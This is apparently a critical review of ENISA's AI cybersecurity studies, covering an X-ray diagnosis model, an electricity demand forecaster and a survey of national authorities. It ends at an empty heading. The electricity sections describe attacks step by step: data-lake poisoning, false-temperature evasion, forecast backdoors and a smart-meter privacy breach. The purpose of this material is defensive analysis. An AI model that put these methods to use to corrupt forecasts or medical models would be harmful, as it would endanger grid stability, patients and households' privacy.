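| Audits, vulnerability scans and patches | Hours of downtime, and a bad update could cause wrong diagnoses |
| Encrypted data transfer | None |
| Limited access rights | Strict rules can delay repairs |
| Authentication of people and devices | Login systems store employees' personal data |
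| Logs and internal audits | Logs contain personal data and can slow the system |
| Training for everyone involved | No direct effect on performance |

Patches involve the most serious trade-off in this group. ENISA is more concerned about an update making the system malfunction than about the downtime.

| AI-specific (11) | Trade-off |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples in the training data | None |
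| A more resilient model design | None |
| A test for poisoning | None |
| A larger training set | More personal data for an attacker to steal |
| Checks on all data the model uses | Delays, and the checks themselves handle patient data |
| Performance monitoring | None, and it keeps the model reliable |
| Less available information about the model | Possible conflict with transparency, and slower repairs |
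| Accuracy criteria and alerts | Some of the data scientists' time |
| Tests under real conditions | A lot of personal data and several types of scanner |
| Reliable radiologists for labelling | None, and it improves accuracy |
| Checks for bias | None, and it may improve accuracy |

The first two entries are too optimistic. A model that has to resist altered images may do worse on unaltered ones, and ENISA itself warns in its introduction that security controls can reduce performance.

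| Data protection (10) | Trade-off |
|---|---|
| A named data controller, who answers for the processing | None |
| Pseudonymised training data | None |
| Checks on the cloud provider and other processors | Time and effort |
| A privacy impact assessment | It may rule out a function |
| Limits on how long the practice keeps data | Deleted data can't train the model |
| A justification for each type of data | The practice may lose useful data |
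| A legitimate interest assessment | Time and effort |
| Data minimisation | Slower investigation of a breach |
| Privacy by design | Lost functions and less evidence after an attack |
| An ethics committee and external audits | Cost |

ENISA contradicts itself on pseudonymised data. It says that pseudonymisation has no effect on security, but under data minimisation it says that the missing names make a breach harder to investigate.

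The controls are often specific. ENISA names TLS 1.3 for encrypting data in transit and OAuth 2.0 for authorising requests between devices, and it recommends an alert when one patient gets several low probability scores. For most of the weaknesses, it also lists who is involved. These details make the study much more practical than Layer II.

The study does not put its recommendations in order of priority. ENISA's definition of a medical practice includes a doctor working alone. That doctor would need to run a system for issuing digital certificates, have a security team analyse the logs, and have a specialist take apart a scanner to look for weaknesses. No small practice could do all of this. A small practice should start by keeping the databases private, requiring a second login step for everyone who can open them, and having a second radiologist check a sample of the labels.

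### What a more robust model might cost

A hypothetical example shows why the supposedly free controls need a closer look. Suppose the practice examines 12,000 patients a year, 10% of whom have osteoporosis. The model's recall, the share of diseased patients it finds, is 95%, and adversarial training lowers it to 93%.

Extra patients missed = 1,200 × (0.95 − 0.93) = 24 a year

Suppose an attacker adds noise to every image for one month, during which 100 patients have osteoporosis. The ordinary model's recall falls to 45% that month, and the hardened model's falls to 83%.

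| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in a year without an attack | 60 | 84 |
| Missed in a year with a one-month attack | 110 | 94 |

Hardening makes the model miss 24 more patients in a year without an attack and 16 fewer in a year with one. On average, it reduces missed cases only if the chance of an attack is above 60% a year. The radiologist will catch some of the cases that the model misses, but this doesn't change the 60% threshold as long as they catch the same share with or without hardening or an attack.

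With these numbers, the practice would do better to spend its time keeping intruders out of the scanner. But if hardening lowered recall by only 0.1 percentage points, it would be worthwhile even if attacks were rare.

The practice could also restore the recall by lowering the score at which the model flags patients. ENISA notes that radiologists would rather have a false alarm than miss the disease. But if the share of healthy patients the model flags rose from 10% to 13%, radiologists would have to handle 324 more false alarms a year.

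The practice would find it hard to measure any of this. Its test set has 200 images, of which 100 show the disease, so a drop from 95% to 93% is a difference of two X-rays, which chance alone could easily produce. ENISA's study contains no measurements that could help, because ENISA trained no model and carried out no attack.

### Anonymised or pseudonymised?

ENISA describes the earlier patients' X-rays as "anonymised" in two tables but as "pseudonymised" in another table and in the relevant control. Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR because nobody can link them to a person, whereas pseudonymised data are still personal data, so patients keep their rights and the practice must limit how long it stores the data.

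The practice keeps a list that links each number to a name, so its data are only pseudonymised. Deleting the list might not make them anonymous. In RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, the computer scientist Li Xiong explains that medical images can carry patient-specific information even without obvious identifiers. The records also include age, sex and BMI. A practice that followed the wrong table might keep the images forever and refuse a patient's request to delete them.

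ENISA's choice of legal basis is also open to dispute. ENISA relies on the practice's legitimate interest in faster and better diagnosis, and describes the practice as a private company. But its definition of a medical practice also includes public hospitals, and the GDPR doesn't let public authorities rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their tasks. ENISA adds that the processing is in the patients' vital interest because they get appointments sooner. But the vital interest basis is mainly for protecting someone's life, and a shorter wait would rarely qualify.

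Elsewhere, ENISA says the practice may collect data only with the patient's clear consent. If the legal basis is legitimate interest, the GDPR doesn't require consent, though national health law might. Asking for it anyway could mislead patients, who would expect the processing to stop if they refused.

Health data need a further justification under the GDPR. ENISA uses the exception for medical care, which suits diagnosing a patient but is less convincing for training a model on data from thousands of earlier patients. ENISA calls the training data research data when it discusses storage periods, and research has its own exception. The practice should treat diagnosis and training as separate purposes and find a legal basis for each.

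To reconcile secrecy about the model with transparency, one of ENISA's controls suggests telling patients that the model doesn't directly use their data. That would make matters worse, because the model in this scenario does use their X-ray, age, sex and BMI. Another control mentions "predicting energy consumption", a phrase apparently left over from the electricity study. Perhaps ENISA adapted both studies from one template without checking every sentence.

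### Medical device rules

Little in the study is specific to medicine apart from the scenario. The eight general controls match Layer I and the 11 AI controls match Layer II. The other ten come mostly from data protection law, which applies to every sector. ENISA doesn't mention the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which would be the obvious content for Layer III.

The regulation covers software for diagnosis. Manufacturers must develop it according to the state of the art, which includes information security, and must tell users what security the surrounding network needs. A medical practice that builds its own model could have a manufacturer's duties. The rules are lighter for devices that a health institution makes for its own use, but the general safety and performance requirements still apply.

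MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019) explains these requirements. The MDCG is a group of representatives from all member states, and its guidance is not binding. The guidance lists 18 security capabilities for devices, including automatic logoff, backups and malware protection. None covers poisoned training data or altered model inputs, so a manufacturer of medical AI would still need something like ENISA's AI-specific controls.

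The regulation places legal duties only on manufacturers, but the MDCG also expects hospitals to secure their networks, train staff, install patches and promptly report suspected security events to the manufacturer. Any change to a device, including a patch, should follow the manufacturer's published instructions. This limits the automatic patching that ENISA recommends. If the hospital bought its X-ray model as a medical device, it should turn on automatic updates only when the manufacturer allows them.

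The MDCG also considers that security measures can endanger patients, a trade-off ENISA leaves out when it balances security, privacy and performance. A screen that goes blank after a few minutes protects personal data, but during an operation it could hide the patient's vital signs. In an emergency, doctors must be able to reach the controls of an implanted heart device without delay. This is less of a problem for the osteoporosis model, because nobody needs its score within seconds.

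The guidance has been tested more in practice than ENISA's 29 controls, for which ENISA reports no trial. Six EU-funded projects applied the guidance to case studies, according to *MDCG 2019-16 Guidelines*. One of them, NEMECYS, tried it in four cases and recommended improvements for the next revision, SINTEF reports.

The guidance dates from December 2019, was revised in July 2020, and is due for another revision. Team-NB (2026), an association of the organisations that assess medical devices before they go on sale, called for an update in February 2026. It also wants a harmonised standard and suggests basing it on the existing IEC 81001-5-1. A harmonised standard is a European standard, and anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

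A proposed revision of the regulation, which RegDesk dates to December 2025, would give ENISA a role in overseeing the cybersecurity of medical devices. Team-NB welcomes this but wants medical device authorities to keep the final say on patient safety and on which devices remain available. It also opposes detailed technical rules in the law, because attackers change their methods faster than legislators can respond. Detailed advice is still necessary, but it fits better in guidance and standards.

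### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on the exchange and reuse of health data, could change where the practice gets its X-rays. It entered into force on 26 March 2025. According to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*, it generally applies from 26 March 2027, and other parts follow in 2029, 2031 and 2035. Medical images are due to be included in the cross-border exchange of patient records by 2031, according to MyBusinessFuture's *EHDS is law*.

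The regulation allows "secondary use" of health data, which is use for purposes other than treating the patient. These purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms in medical devices, according to Johner Institute's *EHDS European Health Data Space*. Mondaq's *The European Health Data Space Regulation* says companies will get only anonymised or pseudonymised data. Patients can opt out of certain secondary uses at any time without giving a reason, according to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025). This differs from ENISA's demand for clear consent, because the data of patients who do nothing remain available.

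Data from other hospitals could make the model fairer and more reliable, since ENISA wants tests with many kinds of patients and scanners. But the data could also include labels from radiologists the practice doesn't know. Before training on these images, the practice should have its own radiologists relabel a sample from each hospital and exclude any hospital whose labels differ too often from theirs.

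## The electricity study: forecasting demand on the grid

A national electricity supplier has to decide every day how much power its plants should generate the next day. ENISA's electricity study describes a hypothetical supplier that uses two AI models to help with this decision. ENISA lists ten threats to the models and proposes 23 controls. The supplier can't check a forecast against actual demand until the next day, whereas a radiologist can catch a wrong score by looking at the X-ray.

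### Why supply must match demand

Power plants have to generate as much electricity as people use, from second to second. Generators across continental Europe turn in step, producing current at 50 cycles per second (50 hertz). If people use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If the plants supply too much, it rises. A large deviation can damage equipment, so plants disconnect to prevent that, which can turn a shortage into a blackout.

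Some power plants take hours to start, so the supplier needs a forecast of demand, which engineers call "load", the day before. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) lists the decisions that depend on this forecast: which plants to start, how much each should generate, how much reserve to hold and when to do maintenance. Wind and solar power make planning harder because their output changes with the weather.

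Storage could reduce the need to match electricity supply with demand. ENISA writes that nobody can store energy on a large scale, yet it also expects the supplier to use its forecasts to decide whether to store surplus renewable power. Pumped water and batteries can store electricity, but most countries have too little storage to do without day-ahead planning.

### Two models and a subtraction

The supplier wants to burn as little fuel as possible. It forecasts tomorrow's demand and tomorrow's renewable output, and the difference is what its conventional plants must generate:

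conventional generation = forecast demand − forecast renewable output

| | Demand model | Renewable output model |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | SARIMAX, a statistical model for data with repeating patterns | A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step |
| Inputs | Past consumption, population statistics, a calendar of holidays and events | Past output, sunshine, cloud cover, wind speed, technical data on panels and turbines |
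| Outside sources | Public statistics and calendars | Weather services |
| Household data | Yes, as totals | No |

A much simplified version of the demand model shows how it works:

D̂ₜ = c + 0.6·Dₜ₋₁ + 0.3·Dₜ₋₇ + β·Hₜ

The forecast D̂ₜ for 7 p.m. tomorrow depends on demand at 7 p.m. today (Dₜ₋₁), demand at that hour a week before the forecast day (Dₜ₋₇), and whether tomorrow is a holiday (Hₜ). Fitting the model to past data gives the constants c and β and the two demand weights, for which 0.6 and 0.3 are illustrative values.

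The supplier runs both models on its own servers. Its data scientists build them, its engineers and network administrators move the data, and its operations team reads the results on a dashboard and decides which plants to switch on. The results are only advisory, and the team also has other indicators, such as a minimum amount of energy to produce.

ENISA gives one company the work that several usually share, such as running the grid, running the market and generating power. This keeps the scenario simple but hides the need to divide responsibility between companies. For example, if a grid operator buys its forecast from another firm, the two have to agree on who checks the data.

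The demand model also has no temperature input, although heating raises demand in cold weather and air conditioning raises it in hot weather. A real supplier would probably include temperature, which would give an attacker another input to manipulate.

### What the supplier can and can't tolerate

ENISA rates the need for availability as low because the supplier can go back to its old forecasting methods for up to half a week before the extra work becomes too much. Integrity is critical because altered data or a badly trained model could make the supplier generate far too much or too little. Confidentiality is critical because readings from household meters reveal how people live, even though much of the other data is public. The need for traceability is high, so the supplier must be able to identify who changed the models and who looked at personal data.

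A missing forecast is therefore much less serious than a wrong one. If the supplier's operations team suspects an attack and doubts the model's output, it should switch to the old method and investigate. ENISA doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the ratings.

Four of the ten threats concern security: compromised components, poisoning, human error and data disclosure. The other six concern the misuse of personal data, for example collecting more data than is needed for the forecast or using it to change people's bills. ENISA rates the severity of disruption to electricity production as high, one level below critical.

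### An attack on the consumption data

ENISA's main poisoning example is a worm that spreads through smart meters and makes them report false readings. The model learns from these readings and overestimates demand. But ENISA says the worst outcome is too little power, which would require the model to underestimate demand.

Falsifying meter readings is a harder way to make a forecast too low than too high. Suppose 10 million homes each use 1.2 kilowatts at the evening peak. A false reading can hide at most the 1.2 kilowatts the household uses, so an attacker needs a million meters to hide 1,200 megawatts (MW). Adding 1,200 MW of false demand takes only about 111,000 meters, if each reports ten times the true figure. ENISA's control compares each reading with the household's past use, which would easily detect a tenfold jump.

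An attacker could do more with access to the data lake, the central store for all the supplier's data. Suppose real demand at 7 p.m. is 40,000 MW every day.

1. A data scientist installs a code library that an attacker has tampered with, and the attacker takes over the workstation.
2. The attacker lowers the recorded demand for 7 p.m. by 5%, or 2,000 MW. Spread over every city, the change looks like a mild evening.
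3. The demand model reads the false figure the same night. With a weight of 0.6, tomorrow's forecast falls by 1,200 MW.
4. The dashboard shows a forecast 3% too low, and the operations team schedules too little generation.
5. The attacker repeats the change every day. The supplier retrains its models automatically each week, so the new model learns from the false figures.

ENISA would call this attack poisoning, but the damage begins in step 3, before any retraining. At that point the attack is evasion, because the attacker has changed an input to an uncompromised model. ENISA doesn't list evasion as a threat to the forecaster.

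This gap weakens several of the controls against poisoning. ENISA suggests training on many years of data so that a few false values matter less, but the model still gives the most recent figures the most weight. ENISA also suggests bagging, which means training several models on different data and combining their forecasts. If poisoned training data makes one of five forecasts 10% too low, the average is only 2% too low, and the median is unaffected. But if all five models use the same false figure for today, all their forecasts will be wrong.

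ENISA applies the STRIP test, which looks for hidden triggers, to the wrong model. It tests the neural network by replacing a week of summer weather with winter weather and checking that the forecast changes. ENISA proposes no such test for the other model, which uses the consumption data.

Testing and monitoring could also miss the attack. The supplier tests its models on the most recent 15% of the data, which would include the false figures. It also compares each forecast with real demand, but if it takes those demand figures from the data lake, it is comparing the forecast with the attacker's numbers.

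A better check, which ENISA doesn't mention, is to compare consumption in the data lake with the flows measured on the grid. Consumption must equal generation plus imports, minus exports and line losses, and control rooms measure these flows separately. If those measurements give 40,000 MW and the data lake gives 38,000 MW, something is wrong. The supplier should make this comparison before each forecast and put the head of forecasting in charge of it. Staff could test the check by lowering the values in a copy of the data by 5% and seeing whether the alarm goes off. A human should also approve each retrained model, at least when its forecasts differ noticeably from the old model's.

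### What a 3% error does to the grid

Suppose demand is 40,000 MW and renewables supply 12,000 MW, so conventional plants must supply 28,000 MW. The grid operator has 2,000 MW of reserves, which are plants and batteries kept ready to cover a shortfall. The last column adds the unrelated failure of a 1,000 MW plant.

| Forecasts | Scheduled conventional generation | Shortfall | Reserves left | Shortfall after reserves if a plant fails |
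|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 28,000 MW | 0 | 2,000 MW | 0 |
| Demand 3% too low | 26,800 MW | 1,200 MW | 800 MW | 200 MW |
| Demand 3% too low, renewables 5% too high | 26,200 MW | 1,800 MW | 200 MW | 800 MW |
| Demand 3% too high | 29,200 MW | None, with a surplus of 1,200 MW | 2,000 MW | 0 |

The 3% error uses up most of the reserves the operator keeps for accidents, though it doesn't cause a blackout on its own. The two models' errors add up when one underestimates demand and the other overestimates renewable output.

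The operator would have time to react, because demand would run above the forecast for hours before the evening peak. It could start gas plants or buy power from neighbouring countries. If the shortfall still reached the grid, the fastest reserves in continental Europe would respond automatically within 30 seconds, and slower ones would take over within minutes. The operator could also pay factories to use less power. As a last resort, it would cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid (load shedding).

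The more likely result of an underestimate is a higher bill for the supplier. If it has to replace 1,200 MW for three hours at €100 more per megawatt-hour than planned, the error costs €360,000. An overestimate also costs money because plants burn fuel unnecessarily or wind farms have to shut down.

### Experiments with false temperatures

Researchers had shown how to attack load forecasts four years before ENISA's study. Chen and colleagues tested three types of neural network that forecast load from past load, the time and the temperature. Their attacker could change only the temperatures, which utilities usually get from outside weather services, and didn't know the model's parameters. The attacker looks for false inputs X̃ that solve this problem:

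minimise γ·f(X̃), subject to ‖X̃ − X‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f is the forecasting model and X contains the true inputs. Setting γ to 1 lowers the forecast, and setting it to −1 raises it. The limit ε keeps the change to the temperatures small enough to go unnoticed.

The researchers tried two ways of fooling the forecasting model with false temperatures without knowing its parameters. In the first, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, finds false temperatures that fool it, and uses them on the real model. In the second, the attacker sends the real model a limited number of queries with different temperatures and estimates how it responds, which is possible if a company sells forecasts as an online service. In simulations with real load data, changes of a few degrees raised operating costs and could lead to load shedding or schedules that the generators couldn't follow.

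*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) gives figures for the second method. Over 300 hours, the attacker tried to raise the forecast in the first half and lower it in the second. Shifting temperatures by at most 1°F (0.6°C) changed the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours. Shifts of up to 5°F (2.8°C) caused errors of more than 1,200 MW on Swiss load, roughly 17% of Switzerland's average load of about 7,000 MW. These figures are for the worst hours, not averages. The attack did about as well as one with full knowledge of the model.

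The attack wouldn't work unchanged on ENISA's demand model, which doesn't use temperature. The renewable output model is more exposed because it depends on outside data about sun, cloud and wind. ENISA recommends encrypting this data in transit, auditing the provider once a year and comparing several sources. Encryption doesn't help if someone has broken into the weather service. Comparing sources helps more, but forecasts from two uncompromised services can easily differ by more than 0.6°C, so the comparison would catch only larger changes. Taking the median of three services would force the attacker to compromise two of them.

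### What researchers have done since

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to what a bad forecast does to the grid. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines recovery from a blackout, when operators reconnect a local grid piece by piece and need to know how much power the next neighbourhood will draw. In the attack it studies, an attacker changes a few of the forecast's inputs, such as public weather data. If the forecast is 3 MW and the neighbourhood draws 4 MW, the available generators may not cope without the large reserves of a national grid, and the restoration can fail.

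The paper also warns that attackers can query cloud forecasting services without entering the operator's network. The supplier in ENISA's study avoids this risk by running its models on its own servers, although it still takes weather data from outside.

*Mind the Intention* (2026) examines backdoors rather than false inputs. Its method, GridTroj, plants a backdoor in a forecasting model and tailors that backdoor to the disruption the attacker wants to cause on a local distribution grid. The researchers report that the attack is effective and hard to notice.

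The supplier in ENISA's study would find such a backdoor hard to detect because it judges its models by average error. If a model is normally off by 400 MW and a backdoor makes it wrong by 2,000 MW on one day of the year, the average error for the year rises only to about 404 MW. The supplier would also need to look at the worst days and test the model on unusual combinations of weather and calendar dates.

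*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) applies an outlier-resistant regression method to tampered load data. One of its three simulated attacks raises a random k% of the load values by p% each. If k is 20 and p is 30, average recorded load rises by about 6%, and an ordinary regression will forecast too much demand. A method that looks for outliers has a good chance against large errors in a minority of values. It would probably do worse against an attacker who lowers every value by 5%, because no single value would stand out.

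All of this evidence comes from experiments with models and data. It shows that evasion belongs on the supplier's list of threats, but not how often anyone attacks real forecasts.

### An attack on a household's privacy

The supplier's smart meters normally report a household's total consumption once a day, or every hour or half-hour if the customer agrees. The readings travel over the power lines to a concentrator, a device at a local substation that collects data from the whole area. There the supplier removes names, addresses, phone numbers and meter numbers and adds up the consumption. Only the city and the total go to the data lake.

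An attacker therefore has to strike before the readings are added together.

1. The attacker exploits a flaw in the meter in their own home, or breaks into the substation.
2. From the meter, they reach the concentrator through the supplier's network.
3. They copy the records that still contain names and addresses.
4. They find a home that uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours per half-hour from 8 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. every weekday, about enough for a fridge, and ten times as much in the evening.
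5. They sell the address to a burglar, who now knows when the house is empty.

ENISA also mentions phishing, divorce and job loss as possible results, since a spouse or employer could learn when someone was at home. Daily readings reveal less but still show when a family is on holiday.

ENISA recommends a second login step for staff who can open the concentrator, regular security audits, and an alarm when a meter contacts the concentrator unusually often. It expects administrators to share one account for the meters and to keep its password in a protected gateway. Sharing an account makes it hard to meet the requirement that every action be traceable to whoever took it, unless the gateway records who used the account and when.

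Two of the other controls conflict. The concentrator should delete household readings as soon as it has added them up, but it should also catch false data by comparing each new reading with the household's earlier ones, which requires keeping some history. The supplier could keep a typical range for each meter instead of the full readings, and leave out names and phone numbers, which the forecast doesn't need.

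ENISA's anonymisation works only if enough homes share a concentrator. If a concentrator serves three homes and two are empty, its total is the third family's consumption. ENISA therefore has the supplier collect data only in areas with many households, which leaves rural demand out of the forecast.

The forecast may not need household data, although ENISA claims that predicting demand would be impossible without it. The experiments with false temperatures used past load for whole systems, and a supplier can measure total load at a substation without reading household meters. Those measurements would also be hourly. ENISA's supplier wants hourly forecasts but has hourly readings only from customers who consented. A supplier that already measures load at its substations could avoid this privacy attack on its forecaster, although it would still have to protect the meters it uses for billing.

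### The two studies side by side

The European Commission says ENISA published two sector studies because each business domain has its own requirements and threats. Comparing the two studies gives little support for this claim.

| | Electricity forecaster | X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Low | Low |
| Integrity | Critical | Critical |
| Confidentiality | Critical | Critical |
| Traceability | High | High |
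| Integrity of personal data, from the person's point of view | Low | Critical |
| Threats in both studies | Compromised components, poisoning, human error, disclosure and six kinds of misuse of personal data | The same ten |
| Threats in one study only | None | Evasion, inaccurate data, a biased or unsuitable model |

Only one rating differs, and it depends on how the organisation uses the data. ENISA leaves billing out of the scenario, so a false meter reading doesn't harm the household, but a false X-ray can lead to the wrong treatment.

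Twenty controls appear in both studies under nearly the same names.

| Controls | Electricity | X-ray | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security, such as access rights, patches and logs | 8 | The same 8 | None |
| AI-specific: resilient design, poisoning test, larger training set, data checks, less public information | 5 | The same 5 | Resilient design targets poisoning in one study and evasion in the other |
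| Data protection, such as storage limits and impact assessments | 7 | The same 7 | None |
| Reliable sources | Data providers | Radiologists who label images | Type of training data |
| Removal of identities | Totals for many homes | Random numbers instead of names | The forecast needs only totals |
| Consent for detailed readings | 1 | None | Personal data |
| Adversarial examples in training | None | 1 | ENISA left out evasion |
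| Performance monitoring, accuracy criteria, tests under real conditions | None | 3 | Mostly presentation |
| Bias checks and an ethics committee | None | 2 | The X-ray score concerns one person |
| Checks on the cloud provider | None | 1 | Choice of hosting |
| Total | 23 | 29 | |

None of these differences clearly comes from electricity as a sector. Whether a hospital or an electricity supplier needs to check a cloud provider, for example, depends on where it runs its model. ENISA leaves monitoring out of its list of electricity controls but includes it in the description of the system. Monitoring is easier for an electricity supplier because it learns the true demand the next day.

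Personal data explains much more. Nine of the 23 electricity controls concern privacy alone, and a supplier that forecast demand from substation measurements wouldn't need them for its forecaster. Personal data also changes the drawbacks of some shared controls. For example, a larger training set puts more patients' data at risk in the X-ray case, but doesn't add this risk for electricity because the supplier stores only totals.

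The sector affects how much damage a threat can do. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, Spurling, Wyatt and colleagues reviewed AI applications for power grids in the US, the EU, China and the UK. They conclude that many of the risks aren't unique to electricity but are more serious there because the system is so critical. ENISA likewise says in the conclusion to both studies that the similarity of the threats is unsurprising and that their impact depends on context.

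The overlap may also come from a template that ENISA seems to have used for both studies. One row of the electricity study's summary table refers to attacks on a "home assistant", which is not part of the scenario. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the sectors need the same controls. A study that began with the grid might have included the comparison of consumption with generation, a limit on how far one forecast can change the schedule, and a plan for restoring power without the model.

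### The network code on cybersecurity

The EU now has binding security rules for part of the electricity sector. The network code on cybersecurity, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, entered into force in June 2024, a year after ENISA's study. It covers cyber risks to electricity flows between member states. A draft had existed since 2022, but ENISA doesn't mention it in the study.

Under the code, national authorities use an index of the possible consequences of a cyberattack to identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" entities. These entities must then take measures that ENISA could only recommend.

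| Subject | ENISA's advice in 2023 | Duty under the network code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Analyse the risks to all assets at the start | Repeat the assessment every three years |
| Controls | Adapt the 23 controls to the company's situation | Apply minimum controls, or advanced ones for critical-impact entities |
| Management | Document the system and train staff | Run a cybersecurity management system |
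| Suppliers | Audit data providers, ideally once a year | Apply security controls to the supply chain |
| Attacks | Analyse logs for anomalies | Report a reportable attack within four hours of recognising it as such |
| Practice | No exercises | Hold an exercise every three years, for critical-impact entities |
| Proof | Carry out internal audits | Demonstrate compliance to the authority, for critical-impact entities |

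The code covers responsibility and proof much better than ENISA's study does. A critical-impact grid operator can't skip exercises because of the expense, and an authority can ask it to show that its controls are in place. The code is less helpful for choosing controls, because it doesn't list the minimum and advanced ones. Grid operators propose those controls, and the authorities approve them.

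The code also doesn't specify how to protect a forecasting model. An operator would first have to decide whether forecasting counts as a process that could seriously affect cross-border flows. It might well, since neighbouring countries' reserves would help cover a 1,200 MW error on a 40,000 MW grid. The operator would then have to include false weather data and altered consumption records in its risk assessment. The supply chain rules may not cover a public weather service that provides free data without a contract. ENISA's advice to compare several sources is still useful for that part of the work.

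## The survey of national authorities

Polemi and Praça sent their questionnaire to national competent authorities that deal with cybersecurity, AI or both, and received ten responses. They wanted to know how these authorities checked that organisations followed binding rules on AI, and whether any state already applied parts of the proposed AI Act.

### Thirty questions in five areas

Polemi and Praça took five policy areas from national AI strategies and divided 30 questions among them.

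| Policy area | Main subjects | Questions | Marked mandatory in the text | Marked mandatory in the charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Education, training, awareness | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| From the lab to the market | Research funding, testing, help for companies | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Networking | Incidents, threat information, metrics, audits, sanctions | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Security of the systems that host AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
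| Regulation | Data quality, certification, product rules | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 30 | 8 | 19 |

Polemi and Praça write that 14 questions were mandatory, but neither full set of labels adds up to 14. The chart labels for the first four areas add up to 14, so perhaps the figure leaves out regulation.

The charts mark questions 19 and 21 as mandatory, yet Polemi and Praça write in one place that nobody answered them and in another only that nobody reported anything about AI in response. This discrepancy makes blank answers hard to interpret, because either the two questions were optional in practice or some authorities gave answers that had nothing to do with AI.

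The way the survey groups its questions into areas also affects the results. Polemi and Praça conclude that human capital, the lab-to-market area and networking yielded the most insights, but those three areas contain 22 of the 30 questions. Four of the networking questions, on metrics, audits, risk assessment and sanctions, would fit better under regulation.

### What the ten states reported

On human capital, most states worked with universities or similar bodies on cybersecurity, but most had no AI security topics ready to teach. None had a course module on AI security or had included the subject in a cybersecurity exercise, though one offered self-study material. None had run an awareness campaign on AI security, but two published studies regularly, and one had a label for digitally responsible businesses that covered security, privacy and trustworthy AI.

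The guidance was more substantial. Four states mentioned measures such as collecting examples of good practice. Two states had guidance on security and risk management for the whole AI life cycle, though Polemi and Praça don't make clear whether these were among the four. One of the two presented its guidance in a webinar that reached more than 500 people. One state also gave organisations a tool to assess their own AI security.

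In the lab-to-market area, two states mentioned projects that use AI to improve cybersecurity, rather than projects to secure AI. Only one mentioned research on using AI securely. Three had sandboxes, cyber ranges or other platforms where companies could test products, but these were for digital products in general. Most states had not told companies about any security requirements for AI products, and expected the AI Act to explain how to do so.

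The answers on networking were similar. Three states wanted organisations to report AI incidents through the ordinary procedures for cyber incidents, and three shared information about AI threats through existing channels. One state had no AI incidents on record, which could mean that none had happened or that nobody had recognised one.

The table brings together the questions about supervision from all the areas.

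| Supervisory task | States that reported something specific to AI |
|---|---|
| Set metrics that organisations must use | 0 |
| Check whether AI products meet security requirements | 0, though one state left this to outside companies |
| Require dynamic risk assessment, which organisations update as the system changes | 0 |
| Establish auditors or certification bodies for AI security | 0 |
| Evaluate the security of AI systems | 0 |
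| Publish criteria for judging controls | 1, for AI in the cloud |
| Monitor AI systems over their life cycle | 2, one with an ethics committee and one with a register |
| Monitor the quality of training data | 1, through the register and impact assessments |
| Impose duties on testing and human oversight | 1, with the criteria of the proposed AI Act |
| Punish failures to protect data and models | 1, which mentioned a new legal framework but no specific sanction |

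The register is the most concrete of these measures. All public bodies in that state, and all medium and large companies that operate AI, had to record their systems and what they did to keep them safe. Public bodies also had to assess the effects of an AI system before first using it. An authority can use a register to find systems to check, but the entries are the organisations' own accounts of their security, so someone still has to inspect the systems.

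### How much ten answers can show

Polemi and Praça treat the ten responses as ten member states, which is 37% of the EU's 27. They don't name the states or give the number of authorities they contacted. Even a random sample of ten could miss a good deal. Suppose five of the 27 states had auditors for AI security. The chance that none of the five would be in the sample is the number of ways to choose ten from the other 22, divided by the number of ways to choose ten from 27:

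C(22, 10) / C(27, 10) ≈ 0.08

A result of zero out of ten means that such auditors were probably uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out. The sample was also self-selected, and authorities with something to report may have been more likely to answer. If so, the EU as a whole was doing worse than these figures suggest.

All the answers are self-reported, and Polemi and Praça describe no check on them. An authority may also not know what others in its country are doing. For example, a cybersecurity agency might answer that nobody monitors training data when the data protection authority has started doing so.

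Some of the questions are ambiguous. One asks whether the authority has built "or plans to build" links with educational institutions, and another asks about incident procedures in the same way, so a yes could mean that these exist or are only planned. A blank answer could mean that the state has no policy, that the respondent didn't know, or that they ran out of time.

### Was readiness low?

Polemi and Praça conclude in their summary that the authorities' readiness was low, but they don't define readiness or give a scale for it. The conclusion is convincing for enforcement, because an authority with no metrics, auditors or evaluation method couldn't have established whether a hospital's X-ray model was secure.

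But the AI Act didn't enter into force until August 2024, more than a year after ENISA published the results. The authorities surveyed were still waiting for the law, and they had good reason not to design national metrics that it might soon replace.

Polemi and Praça also count measures as AI-related only if they are specific to AI, which fits poorly with their advice to build AI security on existing practices. A state that handles AI incidents through its ordinary procedures has at least started on AI security, though it still needs procedures for attacks on the model itself.

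The survey can't show whether the framework works. Polemi and Praça asked authorities, not the hospitals, insurers and electricity suppliers that have to choose controls. They based the questions on the framework's concepts but didn't ask whether its three layers would make choosing controls easier. The answers do show a demand for guidance, since most of the ten states had no security requirements for AI products yet. This is a good argument for publishing practices in 2023, but it supports a plain list as much as a layered one.

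### The second round

Polemi and Praça recommended repeating the survey periodically to track the authorities' progress. ENISA doesn't appear to have published a second round by November 2026. ENISA's July 2026 recommendations are partly for national authorities, but they cover responding to very fast attacks and don't measure what the authorities can do.

The ENISA Advisory Group has noticed the same gaps. In June 2025, it urged ENISA to help national authorities detect AI-related threats and to add AI incidents to its next Cyber Europe exercise. It also wanted a structured process for reporting, validating and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems.

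A second survey would be more useful if ENISA named the participating states, offered separate answers for "no policy", "planned" and "in force", and asked for a document as evidence of each measure in force. ENISA should also ask how many people work on AI security, which it didn't do in the first survey.

### Who supervises AI in late 2026

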